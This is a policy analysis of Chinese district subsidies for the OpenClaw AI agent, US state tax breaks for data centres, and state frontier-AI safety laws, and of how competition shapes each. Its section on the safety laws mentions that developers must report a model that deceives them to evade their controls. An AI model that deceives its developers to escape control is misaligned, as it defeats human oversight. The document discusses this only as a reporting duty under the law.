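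Some local governments used OpenClaw themselves. Futian, a third Shenzhen district, launched its own version in early March to check permit applications and sort public complaints. In *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), the supplier's chief scientist told China Daily that the system ran on a government network with existing cloud security and that government departments across the country were asking about similar systems.

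### What the districts offered

The table compares three drafts, using the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* and a Xinhua roundup, *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”*.

| | Longgang | Wuxi high-tech zone | Changshu, in Suzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest offer | 10 million yuan of equity investment in a one-person company | 5 million yuan for technology such as robots and automated inspection | 6 million yuan for a one-person company chosen for a talent scheme |
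| Help for companies that use agents | 40% of costs, up to 2 million yuan a year | 20% of purchases for selected projects, up to 2 million yuan | 30% of costs in manufacturing, up to 1 million yuan a year |
| Help for platforms that install OpenClaw for free | A subsidy of unstated size | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 3 million yuan |
| Security terms | None for the software | Limits on permissions and file access, regular attack drills, certification | Support for a service that certifies plugins |

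Wuxi's terms were the most specific. Cloud platforms that provided OpenClaw would have to give it only the minimum permissions and block its access to sensitive files. Wuxi published these rules two days before the industry ministry gave users similar advice, which suggests that a district can set conditions while competing for AI business. Wuxi also required a certificate that OpenClaw worked with Chinese technology, which reduces dependence on foreign suppliers but does little to stop prompt injection.

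The drafts differ most clearly on plugins. Longgang offered developers up to 2 million yuan for work that included writing new plugins for its main industries, but required no security check on them. Changshu planned to have plugins certified, but would support the certifier according to the scale and quality of its work. A certifier that earns more by approving more plugins may become less strict.

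Longgang's subsidies did not necessarily make companies careless. The district offered to pay up to 40% of a project's total cost, so a company that spent an extra 100,000 yuan on securing its agent might get 40,000 back. Having a known provider install the agent for free is also safer than paying a stranger to do it. But the district offered the same percentage to companies that spent nothing on security.

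Cheng (2026) argues in *China's OpenClaw push* that districts have begun to compete over how many agents are running and how much computing power those agents use, instead of competing for companies and workers. If so, officials have a reason to avoid any security rule that slows the installation of agents.

### What happened after March

It is unclear whether Longgang adopted its OpenClaw draft, or how much any district paid under such schemes. By September, Longgang was promoting an AI assistant for companies and giving away 100 billion tokens to run it, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *又一龙搭子投入使用* (2026). An official valued a billion tokens, the most one company could claim, at about 10,000 yuan, so the whole offer was worth about 1 million yuan and would cover 100 companies claiming the maximum. The district had paid out over 10 million yuan in vouchers for factory robots.

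Local governments next competed for one-person companies. By May 2026, 65 cities had 426 communities that offered such companies desks, computing power and other help, according to Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026). Beijing's districts had offered no OpenClaw subsidies in March, but by July several were competing to support these companies. Fengtai would pay up to 3 million yuan towards computing costs, and Dongcheng up to 1 million. Dongcheng cut its public consultation to seven days because companies wanted the policy urgently, according to Beijing News's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖”* (2026). That left security specialists little time to find problems in the draft.

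In October, Longgang launched a provincial pilot zone for AI and robots. By 2028, it aims to have more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices, and 1,000 showcase uses of AI, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *龙岗建设省级AI实验区* (2026). Its plans also mention safety, but it has published no numerical target for it.

The cyber emergency centre said in its March alert that improper installation and use of OpenClaw had already caused some serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). It is unknown whether any of those cases involved a subsidised installation, so the harm done by competition between local governments cannot be determined.

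The episode is also weak evidence of how developers make frontier models safe. An open network port or a malicious plugin is a fault in the software around a model, and a city can require a cloud company to fix it. Whether the model itself would help someone build a weapon depends on how its developer trained and tested it. Prompt injection involves both the surrounding software and the model's training, because developers can train models to resist hidden instructions.

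### Local money for AI safety

China's best-known AI safety institutions are in Shanghai and Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the most capable in China at evaluating frontier models. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks, and researches how models work internally and how to make them trustworthy. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance concentrates on deciding which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones.

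The Shanghai laboratory also develops its own large models, so it may have to evaluate its competitors' models. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can require companies to submit a model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve the model. A developer could therefore ignore its results.

Shenzhen opened a laboratory for the safety and development of generative AI in September 2025, with Tencent and the carmaker XPeng among the companies at the launch, according to Hetao Zone's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025).

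Figures for what these institutions spend on safety are hard to find, and a laboratory's total budget would overstate its safety spending if it also trains models. Local subsidy rules allow a rougher comparison. A revised draft of Longgang's general AI policy, *关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*, would pay a company up to 20 million yuan for computing power and up to 4 million towards building a technical service platform. The platform could offer model testing, but it could equally offer data or training courses.

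The gap between subsidies for computing and for testing is similar in a smaller place, a development zone in the toy-making city of Shantou, Guangdong. *汕头华侨试验区促进AI玩具产业科技创新若干措施* offers a single payment of 150,000 yuan to an accredited testing centre for AI toys, and up to 500,000 yuan a year to each company for computing. If ten companies claimed the maximum, the zone would spend about 33 times as much on computing in one year as on the testing centre. These figures are limits rather than actual spending, and one testing centre can serve many companies.

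Longgang's draft would also reward safety testing directly. A company that sells a new type of robot for the first time would receive 20% of the production cost, and another 10% if the robot passed a safety test, up to a total of 2 million yuan a year. A company that spent 10 million yuan making the robots would reach that limit without the test, so the bonus would give the largest producers no reason to have their robots tested.

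Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that a shortage of computing power leaves them with less for safety testing. They have a motive to say this, because they want the United States to relax its chip controls. If they are right, cities with idle computing centres could help. Many tests only require running a finished model, which a small centre can do if its chips suit the model. A computing voucher that paid only for testing would cost a city no more than an ordinary one.

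Local laws on AI combine safety duties with encouragement to experiment. Shanghai's 2022 regulation on the AI industry requires compliance reviews for products on a high-risk list, but relies on disclosure and later checks for the rest. It also lets government departments list minor violations that they will not punish. Shenzhen's regulation of the same year lets companies try out low-risk products that China has no standards for yet, if the products meet international standards.

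### Whether safety affects officials' careers

Graylin and colleagues report that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. AI safety is not on their list. The list is an outside summary rather than an official scoring system, and an AI failure that angered the public could still count against a leader under social stability.

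Party rules from 2017 make local leaders responsible for cybersecurity, include it in their overall evaluation and allow superiors to punish them after serious failures, such as a large leak of personal data. These rules give a mayor good reason to worry about an AI agent that handles government records, but much less reason to worry about one on a start-up's laptop. They do not cover whether a frontier model is safe.

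Longgang has made the rewards for innovation more explicit. Since 2024 it has looked for ways to use new technology in public building and equipment projects. It now treats officials' record of innovation as an important factor in choosing and promoting them, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (2026). The district's science bureau, discipline commission and audit office have also listed circumstances in which officials are not blamed for a failed trial.

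Such a list can be sensible, since officials who fear punishment for any failure will avoid useful experiments. But it may also excuse carelessness, because an official who tries an AI system can gain credit towards promotion if it works and may avoid blame if it doesn't. The risk to safety depends on whether the list covers failures that proper security checks would have prevented.

### Cash rewards for registered models

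China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the internet regulator, which can run further tests. Technical guidance from 2024 requires the company to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators mainly want to prevent politically sensitive and other banned content, and pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from these last two risks, which matter most for frontier AI.

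Local governments pay companies whose models pass registration. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, adopted a scheme in June 2026 that offers up to 1 million yuan for a company's first registered model, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (2026). That is five times the district's annual limit on computing subsidies for a one-person company. Longgang's revised draft would offer up to 500,000 yuan per model, capped at 2 million per company each year.

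These rewards could lead companies to put models through safety checks just for the money. A company with one model could register separate versions for hospitals, schools, shops and tourism, and claim 2 million yuan from Longgang instead of 500,000. Haizhu pays only for the first registration, which removes that incentive. Wuxi's OpenClaw draft offered 500,000 yuan for registered models that inspect factory products or predict when machines will fail. Companies generally don't need to register models used only in factories, so the reward could encourage them to seek approval that adds little safety.

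The districts can't make the test easier, because provincial and national regulators decide who passes. A reward may also persuade a small company to register properly instead of launching without permission. Its main weakness is that it pays the same for a model that barely passes as for one that does much better, so it gives companies no reason to do more safety work than passing requires. There is no clear evidence yet that companies have split up their models to claim more money.

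Longgang's draft also uses registration in a way that avoids some of these problems. The district would pay up to half of what a company spends on AI model services, but only if the model has national registration or has passed an independent evaluation. Developers would gain from registration or evaluation only if customers wanted their model, and registering four versions of it would earn them nothing extra. The district could raise its standard by accepting only evaluations that test for more serious dangers.

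## How US states bid for data centres

US governors and legislators competing for data centres answer to voters, not to superiors who decide their promotion. Voters may reward them for new jobs and tax revenue or punish them for higher electricity bills. A governor gains from a neighbouring state's loss only if the project comes to the governor's own state, whereas a Chinese official in a promotion tournament can gain simply because a rival fails.

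Even so, 38 states offered tax incentives specifically for data centres by April 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

### What elected officials gain

Local tax revenue is the most dependable benefit. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state's legislature, found that the industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with mature data-centre markets. In East Wenatchee, a small city with a cluster of data centres, the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025. The Washington Department of Revenue (2025) attributed the fall to the data centres. It would save the owner of a $400,000 home $800 a year.

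Jobs are a weaker argument. JLARC reports that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction, but a typical data centre employs only about 50 once it opens, half of them contractors. A Georgia Tech study described in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) found that local employment rose by about 3.5% and electricity prices by about 5% after a data centre opened.

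Voters often can't weigh these benefits and costs in advance, because companies ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements while they look for a site. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to ban public agencies from signing them for data centres, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). The agreements can also strengthen a company's bargaining position, because the company knows every state's offer while each state may know only its own.

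### Bidding as an auction

A company's search for a data centre site works much like an auction in which states raise their offers until only one is left. Suppose a data centre would be worth $100 million to state A, $70 million to state B and $40 million to state C, and would cost the company the same to build and run in each (the figures are invented). C drops out at $40 million and B at $70 million. A wins by offering slightly more than $70 million, so the company receives most of what the project is worth to A.

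States with natural advantages can pay less. If cheap electricity in A would save the company $50 million, A only has to offer slightly more than $20 million:

A's payment = the most B would offer − A's cost advantage over B

In this second case, the incentives don't change where the company builds, because it would choose A for its electricity even if no state offered anything. But if A alone stopped bidding, B's $70 million would outweigh A's $50 million advantage. If every state stopped bidding at once, A would save $20 million, and B and C would lose nothing.

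A state that bids more than a project is worth to it can also raise the price for the others. A governor facing an election may care more about announcing a project than about revenue the state will lose years later. If B's governor is willing to offer $110 million for a project worth $70 million to the state, A has to pay $60 million instead of $20 million.

Real bidding is less precise than this, because most of the tax relief is a standing offer in state law. A company that meets the conditions gets the exemption even if it wasn't considering any other site. So a state that sets its offer high enough to beat a rival for one data centre gives the same relief to all the others that qualify. Companies can then negotiate extra help, such as cheaper electricity or lower property taxes.

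### Why the cost grows with each set of servers

The most expensive incentive is usually an exemption from sales tax. At a 6% rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers would normally pay $60 million in tax. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) explains that Virginia waives this tax, generally for companies that invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs paying one and a half times the average local wage. The exemption also covers software, cooling equipment and backup generators.

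It also covers replacements, and servers wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. They are replaced every two to five years, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a report by LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First.

Suppose a state gains one data centre a year, each with $1 billion of equipment that lasts five years. The exemption costs $60 million a year at first. In the sixth year, the first data centre replaces its equipment while a new one opens, so the cost doubles to $120 million. In the eleventh year it reaches $180 million, although the state is still gaining only one data centre a year. If building stopped after ten years, replacements alone would cost the state $120 million a year.

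Exemptions for replacement servers can account for much of the tax revenue a state gives up to data centres. In April 2026 Washington state ended some of these exemptions, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Governor Ferguson's office expected the change to raise $60 million a year. Ferguson now also wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise just over $25 million a year.

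The economic benefits, by contrast, come mostly during construction. JLARC therefore suggested that Virginia could replace the full exemption with a partial one in 2035.

### What the exemptions cost

In February 2023, Texas officials expected tax exemptions for data centres to cost the state about $130 million in fiscal 2025. Less than two years later, they raised the estimate for the same year to $1 billion, and they now expect a cost of $1.7 billion in 2030. The cost of Illinois's exemptions rose from $10 million in 2020 to $371 million in 2023. LeRoy and Tarczynska, who want states to cancel these exemptions, found that no state limited how much one company could save or how much revenue the state could lose in a year.

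Virginia's exemption saved companies $929 million in fiscal 2023. By fiscal 2025 the figure had reached $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). These totals include local and regional taxes as well as state taxes.

Elsewhere, states often keep the cost secret. Good Jobs First found in 2026 that 14 states, including Indiana, Louisiana and North Carolina, did not disclose how much revenue they lost to data-centre tax breaks, States Newsroom reported. Without these figures, legislators can't tell whether a bid was worthwhile.

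Supporters of the exemptions object to calling them subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that states are making a serious mistake by repealing them. There is a reasonable economic case for not taxing business equipment, since companies pass the tax on to customers, who may then pay sales tax again on the final product. But this is a reason to exempt every company's equipment, not to give data centres a special exemption.

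### Whether incentives change where companies build

Many companies that receive incentives would have chosen the same place anyway. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive it. Evan Mast's *Race to the Bottom?* (2020), a study of property-tax breaks in New York State, found that competition between localities made the breaks larger but had little effect on where businesses located.

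Places that win a project seem to get the promised jobs. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), by Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, compared places that won large projects with the runners-up. The average deal offered $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, and employment in the company's industry rose by about 1,500 in the winning place. The paper did not find strong evidence of wider economic growth.

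For data centres, by contrast, Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Researchers who evaluated Georgia's exemption for that state later used JLARC's figure, so the two evaluations are not independent evidence.

Data centres may well respond to tax more than most businesses do, because equipment makes up much of their cost and many could operate in several states. But Northern Virginia also has an excellent fibre network, major customers nearby and the world's largest cluster of data centres, which would keep attracting some companies even without a tax break. Companies told the auditors that the exemption was important to them, but they would have reason to say so even if it weren't.

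The case for Virginia's exemption depends heavily on the estimate that 90% of the investment would not have come without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring the state and its localities $5.3 billion in tax over five years in exchange for $3.2 billion of tax relief, a net gain of $2.1 billion. If the other 10% of the investment would have come anyway and paid sales tax, Virginia would have collected about $0.9 billion without the exemption, so the exemption looks like a good deal.

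The result reverses if more of the investment would have come anyway. By the department's method, the exemption pays for itself only if at least 75% of the investment depended on it. If 25% did, which is the top of Bartik's range, Virginia would have collected $6.4 billion without the exemption, and offering it would have cost $4.3 billion.

Localities receive $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion, and the state receives only $1.7 billion. The state's share is about 53 cents for each dollar of tax relief, close to JLARC's own estimate that the state gets back 48 cents for each dollar it gives up. A county can therefore profit from a data centre that loses the state money, which helps explain why counties may want data centres even when state budget writers regret them.

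Even if JLARC is right about Virginia, much of that investment might otherwise have gone to other states, since the auditors thought the exemption was influential largely because other states were competing for the same projects.

### The turn against incentives in 2026

Until recently, attempts to cut the incentives mostly failed. Georgia's legislature voted to pause its exemption in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. By the end of April 2026, at least 28 of the 38 states with incentives had considered ending or shrinking them, according to *Data Centers Used To Be A Prize. States Are Having Second Thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026).

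The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours repeal, reported in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) that eight states had passed restrictions on their tax subsidies for data centres and that only Maine had repealed all of its subsidies.

Maine's legislature also voted to ban new data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the ban never became law. Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary ban in principle but vetoed this one because it would have stopped a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The town hoped the project would replace the tax base it lost with the mill, which had accounted for about 22% of the total.

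In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Izaguirre (2026) noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* that the state had almost no large data centres. But by May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new data centres to its grid, Linklaters reports.

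In Virginia, which had much more to lose, the Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats resisted, arguing that this would break a promise and damage the state's image with businesses, according to The Franklin News-Post. After a four-month deadlock, legislators kept the exemption and taxed data centres' electricity instead.

The new tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $9.6 million a year for a data centre that uses 100 megawatts around the clock. Virginia can collect at most $600 million a year from it, less than a third of what the exemption saved companies in fiscal 2025. The tax expires in June 2028. A legislative committee is due to recommend further changes by 15 December 2026.

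Governors of both parties in several other states paused incentives without waiting for a new law, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state policy.

| State | Change in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Law excludes data centres from state business tax incentives | Maine Governor's Office |
| Virginia | Exemption kept; two-year electricity tax added | Wingfield |
| Washington | Law ends some exemptions for replacement servers | Venable |
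| Arizona | Law stops new applications for the exemption until the end of June 2029 | MultiState |
| Oregon | Incentives paused for a study | CBPP |
| Alabama | Shorter time limits on incentives | CBPP |
| Ohio | Governor stopped new applications after May | Venable |
| Illinois | Governor paused incentives from July | MultiState |
| New York | Governor paused permits for large sites for up to a year | Linklaters |

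Some important states changed little. Pennsylvania's July budget left a $2 billion tax exemption in place (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*). The Texas legislature didn't hold a regular session in 2026, but Governor Greg Abbott has promised to work with it in 2027 to repeal the state's sales-tax exemptions for data centres.

If Texas withdraws its exemption, other states will find it safer to follow. In the auction example, A has to pay only because B is bidding, so A can stop once B does. But other states could instead decide to keep their exemptions, because a state with an exemption becomes more attractive as others withdraw theirs.

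### How much tax relief speeds up AI

Sales-tax exemptions are small compared with what companies spend on data centres. In fiscal 2025, companies using Virginia's exemption invested $48.6 billion and saved $1.94 billion in tax, or 4% of what they invested.

If every state ended its tax exemption at once and companies kept their budgets the same, they could build about 4% less. The largest AI data centre has been doubling in size every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and growth at that rate would make up the 4% in about 12 days. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) gives a higher figure for the possible increase in project costs, upwards of 7%, which would take about three weeks to make up.

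The actual delay could be smaller, because a company that fears falling behind might spend more. It could be larger for companies that rely on loans and have little room for higher costs. But sales tax alone seems unlikely to delay frontier AI by more than a few weeks.

If only one state ends its exemption, the effect on the country should be smaller still. Some projects would move to another state, and the rest would stay and pay the tax. Moving can delay a project if the company has to find new land and electricity, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips the company can buy.

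### Why electricity and permits matter more

Building a data centre often involves months of delay, so a state can help a developer more by shortening delays than by cutting taxes. If a company has bought servers that will last five years, each month without electricity wastes 1.7% of their life, so a four-month delay costs more than a 6% sales tax on them. The company can avoid this waste by ordering the servers later, but its AI service will still be delayed.

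JLARC found that data centres need access to power and large, flat sites, which some poorer parts of Virginia lacked. Tax breaks can't make up for a lack of power, and utilities can make large customers wait until the grid has enough capacity. JLARC recommended a law to confirm that utilities may delay service but not refuse it.

Virginia will struggle to supply even half of the demand growth its auditors forecast. Without the state's clean-energy requirements, it would need a large new gas plant about every two years for 15 years. Building such plants sooner lets companies install more computing power in total, whereas a tax exemption mainly affects which state they choose.

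Permits can also delay projects. New York's moratorium could delay one by up to a year, compared with the few weeks that a sales tax might. For now the moratorium probably matters little to frontier AI, because developers can build in states with more data centres and fewer restrictions, but a similar pause in Virginia or Texas would be much more serious.

Competition between states could therefore speed up AI development if it made them approve power plants and sites faster. In 2026 many states were moving towards slower approvals, as voters became more worried about their electricity bills than about losing data centres to neighbouring states.

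### Who pays for mistakes

When demand falls short, US states are better protected than the Chinese cities that own idle computing centres. Data centre companies in Virginia invested about $25 for every dollar of sales tax they avoided in fiscal 2025. If a data centre stands empty, its owner and lenders bear most of the loss. The state also stops losing sales tax on replacement servers, because the owner has no reason to buy any.

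Investors with so much at stake have good reason to check that customers exist before building. They can still misjudge demand, and several companies may build for the same customers, but no official has to fill a data centre to justify having paid for it.

Households are less well protected. A utility may build power plants and lines for data centres that never open or soon close, and recover the cost from its other customers. JLARC warned that a large unpaid bill could bankrupt a customer-owned electric cooperative. It found that data centres were paying their full share of current costs, but that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

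Most of the money US states waste on data centres goes to ones that are in full use. A busy centre replaces its servers on schedule and claims a tax exemption each time, even if it would have opened without the exemption. The Chinese government can look for waste by checking how many chips are idle, but a US state has to estimate what a company would have done without the tax break.

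## How competition between US states affects AI safety law

An AI developer can't easily escape a state's safety law by moving if the law covers everyone who offers a model to the state's residents. Data centres are more mobile, because a company can build in the state next door if one state ends its tax break. California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws with this broad coverage since 2025 while competing for AI investment. Even so, companies have threatened to leave, and legislators have repeatedly softened their bills.

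### Whether competition weakens rules

In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab questioned whether competition between states has to end in a race to the bottom. They modelled many small states that compete for investment by choosing a tax rate and a pollution limit. A state that relaxes its limit attracts investment, which raises local wages, but its residents breathe dirtier air. They found that states choose the efficient limit if they don't tax investment and their officials do what residents want.

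Suppose a looser pollution limit would bring a state $100 million of investment and raise wages by $8 million, but residents would pay $10 million to avoid the extra pollution (the figures are invented). If the state doesn't tax investment, it keeps the strict limit, because it would lose more than it gained. If it taxes investment at 3%, loosening the limit also brings in $3 million of revenue, so the gain rises to $11 million and the state loosens the limit. That revenue comes at the expense of the state that loses the investment, so the country as a whole is $2 million worse off. A state that subsidises investment may instead be too strict, because each new project costs it money.

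In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the legal scholar Richard Revesz used this result to argue against federal minimum standards. A state that can't attract companies with looser pollution rules can use something else, such as weaker protection for workers, so a federal standard may only shift the competition to another area of law. Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state borders is a separate reason for federal rules.

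An AI catastrophe could cross state borders. Illinois has just under 4% of the US population, so its residents would receive about 4% of the national benefit of preventing one. But they would bear little of the cost of a safety law if most developers are elsewhere. Illinois might therefore choose a rule that is too weak or too strict for the country as a whole.

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them rather than give up such a large market. Other states adopted California's limits, and national limits later moved towards them. Companies that already meet a strict rule may want it to spread, because it raises their rivals' costs.

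Studies of whether states race to the bottom on environmental enforcement have had mixed results. David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. It found that states responded to their economic competitors' enforcement, but did not find that they responded mainly when competitors were more lenient, as they should in a race to the bottom. Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) did find this pattern in surface coal mining, where states adjusted their enforcement towards that of competitors when their own was stricter.

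### SB 1047 and the threat to leave California

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and required their developers to put safety measures in place before training began. The final version also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits.

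OpenAI opposed the bill and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied wherever they had their headquarters. He added that technology companies had wrongly predicted the same thing about the state's privacy law. Anthropic, another developer, thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

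Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Newsom did not cite a risk that companies would leave in his veto message, but he did note that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had said that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry. Fear of losing California's lead probably played some part in the veto, though it is impossible to say how much.

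### Three similar laws

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. In the meantime, an expert group he had set up had recommended emphasizing transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests this may have encouraged Wiener to try again.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons such as biological ones, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety or let the state block a release.

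New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and duties. The table compares the three laws. Illinois's incident deadline and penalties come from the engrossed bill, before its final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
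| Developers with the most duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must file ownership and contact details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

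A developer using 100,000 H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models are above this threshold, but cites projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The deadlines do not cover every serious failure. In all three laws, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If hackers stole a developer's best model, the developer might therefore not have to report it. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

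### How the bills changed

The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have allowed a far larger penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

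New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment removed the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

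This is almost the opposite of Vogel's California effect, since a large state's law led another state to weaken its stricter one. Copying makes rules more alike, but they can become stronger or weaker depending on which state the others copy. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme, and charges large developers for its costs.

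Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring the annual audits that California had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must have access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report on its website.

California rejected audits even though Illinois, which has far fewer AI developers, accepted them. This is consistent with fear of losing companies weakening safety laws, since California has the most developers to lose. But Illinois also acted later, when worries about AI had grown. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. California's legislators might have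 kept the audits if they had voted a year later.

When several states regulate the same developer, the developer often follows the strictest rule in practice. A developer that must report an incident to Illinois within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. Californians will also be able to read the audit reports that Illinois requires, so their state can benefit from a rule it decided not to adopt.

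### Whether a developer could escape by moving

If a state's law applies to any model used there, a developer can avoid it only by no longer serving the state, which costs much more in a large state than in a small one.

Suppose a developer has $500 million of annual revenue, the threshold above which most of the duties apply, and all of it comes from US customers in proportion to each state's population. Withdrawing from California would cost it about $58 million a year, from New York $29 million and from Illinois $19 million. Withdrawing from Wyoming would cost less than $1 million. A threat to withhold a model might therefore succeed against Wyoming, but California would find it hard to believe.

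The three laws define their scope differently. California's SB 53 has no clause about where a developer builds its model or where customers use it. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying includes making a model available to outside customers. Illinois requires a developer to file a disclosure statement if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Crowell & Moring concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models users in the three states can access, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

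Models that a company keeps for its own use are an exception. New York's law doesn't cover a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only there, even if the company sells other models to New Yorkers. SB 53 has no such limit, but California might find it harder to justify regulating an unreleased model if its developer had left the state. This matters because all three laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and a developer may have its strongest model for months before anyone else can use it.

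Employment law usually depends on where people work, so moving staff to another state could also weaken their whistleblower protections. A threat to move staff is therefore more credible against a safety law's whistleblower protections than against its duty to publish a framework.

Wiener was therefore largely right that a company could not avoid SB 1047 by leaving California. But a governor could still worry about losing jobs and tax revenue if a company left in protest.

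### States that offer lighter rules

Other states have tried to attract AI companies by promising fewer restrictions. Some use regulatory sandboxes, which let selected companies test products under relaxed rules. Utah set up a programme in 2024 that can reduce penalties for a company while it tests an AI product. A 2025 Texas law lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months while exempt from some state licensing and other requirements.

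Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025. It prevents the state and its local governments from restricting the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources unless a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The law could reassure a data centre company that Montana won't suddenly restrict the company's operations.

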